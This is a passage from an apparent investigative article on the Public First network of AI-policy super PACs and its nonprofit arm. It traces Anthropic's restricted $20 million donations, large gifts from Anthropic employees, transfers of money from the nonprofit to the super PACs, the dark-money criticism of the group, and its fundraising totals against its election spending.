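Defending Our Values PAC registered on the day of the launch. Its amended *Statement of Organization* (2026) is dated 25 November 2025 and lists the network's other two super PACs as affiliates. Public First PAC registered on 12 December, according to Citation Needed. No registration date was found for Jobs and Democracy PAC, but it very probably registered on 25 November or just before. The FEC appears to number committees in sequence, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's number is only 16 below that of Defending Our Values PAC, while Public First PAC's is more than 2,100 higher.

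Donors can give to a super PAC, which must disclose their names, or to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that need not. The nonprofit can spend the money on its own advertising about AI policy. In one campaign, it told viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Many viewers would have taken this for a campaign ad, but Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that such an ad does not necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules, because it does not directly tell anyone how to vote.

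The nonprofit can also transfer the money to a super PAC, which may then ask people to vote for or against a candidate. The super PAC reports Public First Action as the source, and public records do not trace the money further back. Citation Needed lists the first transfer as $50,000 to Defending Our Values PAC on 24 December 2025. In mid-April, it was still the only contribution from the nonprofit that Transformer could find in FEC filings. Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows $23,571 on hand at the start of January, which is consistent with the transfer.

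The same report shows that the committee came to depend on the nonprofit for most of its money. Between January and 3 June, it took in $5.3 million, including $161,000 from individuals and $300,000 from Public First PAC. The other $4.87 million matches the amount that Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists as coming from Public First Action. The summary page lists this money under other receipts, which the form describes as "Dividends, Interest, etc.", so the line for total contributions shows only $461,000.

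Tax law limits how much Public First Action, a nonprofit, can give to super PACs. Politics cannot be its primary activity, which usually means that political work must stay below half of its spending, though the practical limit could be much lower, according to Transformer. For every dollar it sends to a super PAC, it therefore has to spend more than a dollar on nonpolitical work.

A direct gift to a super PAC avoids this limit, but the donor gives up anonymity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes that the committee could use the money for or against candidates. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) names seven other donors for that quarter. Five of them work at Anthropic, including Peter Lofgren, who gave $999,900,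 Shauna Kravec, who gave $500,000, and Jan Leike, who gave $400,000. The other two work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's staff gave about $3.15 million of the $3.41 million the committee raised that quarter.

Public First PAC passed $3.3 million of this money to other committees before the quarter ended and spent none of it on campaign ads. The recipients' filings indicate that nearly all of the $3.3 million went to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Readers of that committee's report can find the original donors' names in Public First PAC's report.

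Most of the money from Anthropic's staff arrived between 8 and 11 June, but Public First PAC did not file its report until late on 15 July. By then Bores, on whom Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent most of its money, had lost. When Manhattan Democrats voted, they could not have learned from Public First PAC's filings that Anthropic employees had just put more than $3 million into the network.

### Anthropic's $20 million

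Anthropic (2026) announced its gift to Public First Action on 12 February. The company wrote that it did not want "to sit on the sidelines" and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. It described the nonprofit's work as educating the public and promoting safeguards, but mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as election money, and many other outlets made the same assumption.

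The transfers would have seemed to confirm it. Citation Needed's list shows that Public First Action sent the super PACs $1 million on 17 February, five days after the announcement, and another $4.5 million on 23 and 24 February.

In April, however, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this restriction during two months of news stories that needed correcting, including some of Transformer's own. Transformer thinks the ambiguity helped the network by making it look like a credible match for Leading the Future. It probably did, because politicians respond to the money they believe a group can spend for or against them, and most would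 have believed the headlines.

By the end of March, the nonprofit had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million. Transformer reasoned that, under the restriction, none of that money could have been Anthropic's, because super PACs exist to influence elections. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, so the money must have come from donors whose names were not public.

This holds as long as Public First Action respected the restriction, and there is no sign that it didn't. Carson told the Times in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million. If so, it would have had no need to break the restriction.

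By the same reasoning, the total had grown to roughly $24.3 million by 30 September, more than four times the April figure. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses filings up to that date, shows that Jobs and Democracy PAC had received about $15.4 million from the nonprofit, Defending Our Values PAC about $7.9 million, and Public First PAC $1 million in February. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that nearly $10 million of this reached Jobs and Democracy PAC in the quarter of the Bores primary. The individuals named in the filings and trackers had given the three committees only a little over $4 million directly.

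On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million for Public First Action, but this does not account for the increase. Anthropic stated, this time in the first paragraph of the announcement, that neither donation could be used to influence a federal, state or local election.

Under the restriction, Anthropic's gifts cannot pay for campaign ads, but they make it easier for Public First Action to buy ads with other donors' money. The tax rule requires the group to spend more on education and other nonpolitical work than on politics. Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on nonpolitical work therefore lets the group send almost a dollar from other donors, whom it does not name, to a super PAC. Anthropic may not have intended this.

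### The dark-money criticism

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues. Transformer found it ironic that the group was hiding the sources of its election money. Several nonprofits were campaigning on AI in April 2026, but according to Transformer, only Public First Action was sending money to super PACs. The group said its policy was not to comment on its donors.

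Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was then the network's largest named donor, having given $500,000 directly to a super PAC. Cohen told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is true, and Transformer accepts that nonprofits often fund super PACs in Washington. But the complaint was that Public First Action asked AI companies to be open while hiding its own donors, and it is no answer to say that other groups hide theirs too.

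Carson told CNBC that some of the donors work for other AI companies, which suggests a better defense of their anonymity. An OpenAI employee might reasonably not want colleagues to know about a gift to a group that opposes the company president's super PAC. This is a good reason to protect someone giving a few thousand dollars, though one OpenAI employee openly gave Public First PAC $5,000 in June. It is a weaker reason to protect whoever supplied most of the $24.3 million, unless that money came from a very large number of small donors, which nobody has claimed.

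The two kinds of transparency also have different purposes, as Transformer acknowledges. Safety disclosures let the public judge whether an AI model is dangerous, while campaign disclosures help prevent corruption. A group could care more about safety disclosures without contradicting itself. But Public First Action also accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, and that charge is harder to make when a group will not identify its own backers.

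Leading the Future discloses more about the sources of its election money than Public First does. For example, all of the $25 million it raised in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, according to filings reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Leading the Future, a super PAC, also sends money to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, whereas Public First's money moves from the nonprofit to super PACs. An anonymous donor to Build American AI is therefore paying for ads about policy, while one to Public First Action may be paying for ads that tell people how to vote.

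Campaign Legal Center criticizes both sides. By its count, AI developers, including Anthropic, and a few wealthy individuals have given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups ahead of the midterms. It wants stricter disclosure rules for all of them, which would require Public First to change more than its rival.

### What the network raised and spent

By its own account, the network had almost reached its target within three months. Carson gave the figure of nearly $50 million in February 2026, when, Axios reported, the group increased its goal to $75 million. In April, Axios quoted Carson as saying that the nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash on hand. If he was using "cash on hand" precisely, the nonprofit must have raised at least about $55 million by then, because it had already given $5.5 million to the super PACs. On 30 June, the group announced that it had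 raised more than $80 million in total, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios).

Anthropic confirmed its own $20 million, but no filing confirms the rest. In April, Transformer asked a spokesman whether the $50 million was in the nonprofit or the super PACs, and how much of it could go to elections, but he did not answer. According to filings, the three super PACs held less than $3 million between them at the end of March, so almost all of the money Carson described must have been in the nonprofit.

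The group does not seem to have published a total since June. Adding Anthropic's July gift to the $80 million would make $100 million, twice the original target. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by 30 June, which suggests that the $80 million did not include the July gift. But the $20 million that arrived in late June is the same size as the gift Anthropic announced three weeks later. If the group had counted a promise from Anthropic as money raised, the total would still be nearer $80 million.

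The filings are much better evidence of the network's election spending. By 1 December, Transformer's trackers showed $18.5 million in direct campaign spending by Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million by Defending Our Values PAC. The total, $26.4 million, is about half the lowest figure danieleth gave for planned election spending. But it is far more than Transformer expected in April, when the super PACs had spent $3.48 million and it suggested the network might be a "paper tiger". It is also close to Gage's total for all the super PACs on the industry's side.

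Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but the two super PACs reported spending for or against only 16 candidates. Ads like the one about Gottheimer may account for some of the difference, since the super PACs don't have to report ads that the nonprofit runs. If the group raised $80 million or more, over $50 million of it either remained unspent or went to uses other than the super PACs' direct campaign spending, and the filings do not show how much went to each.
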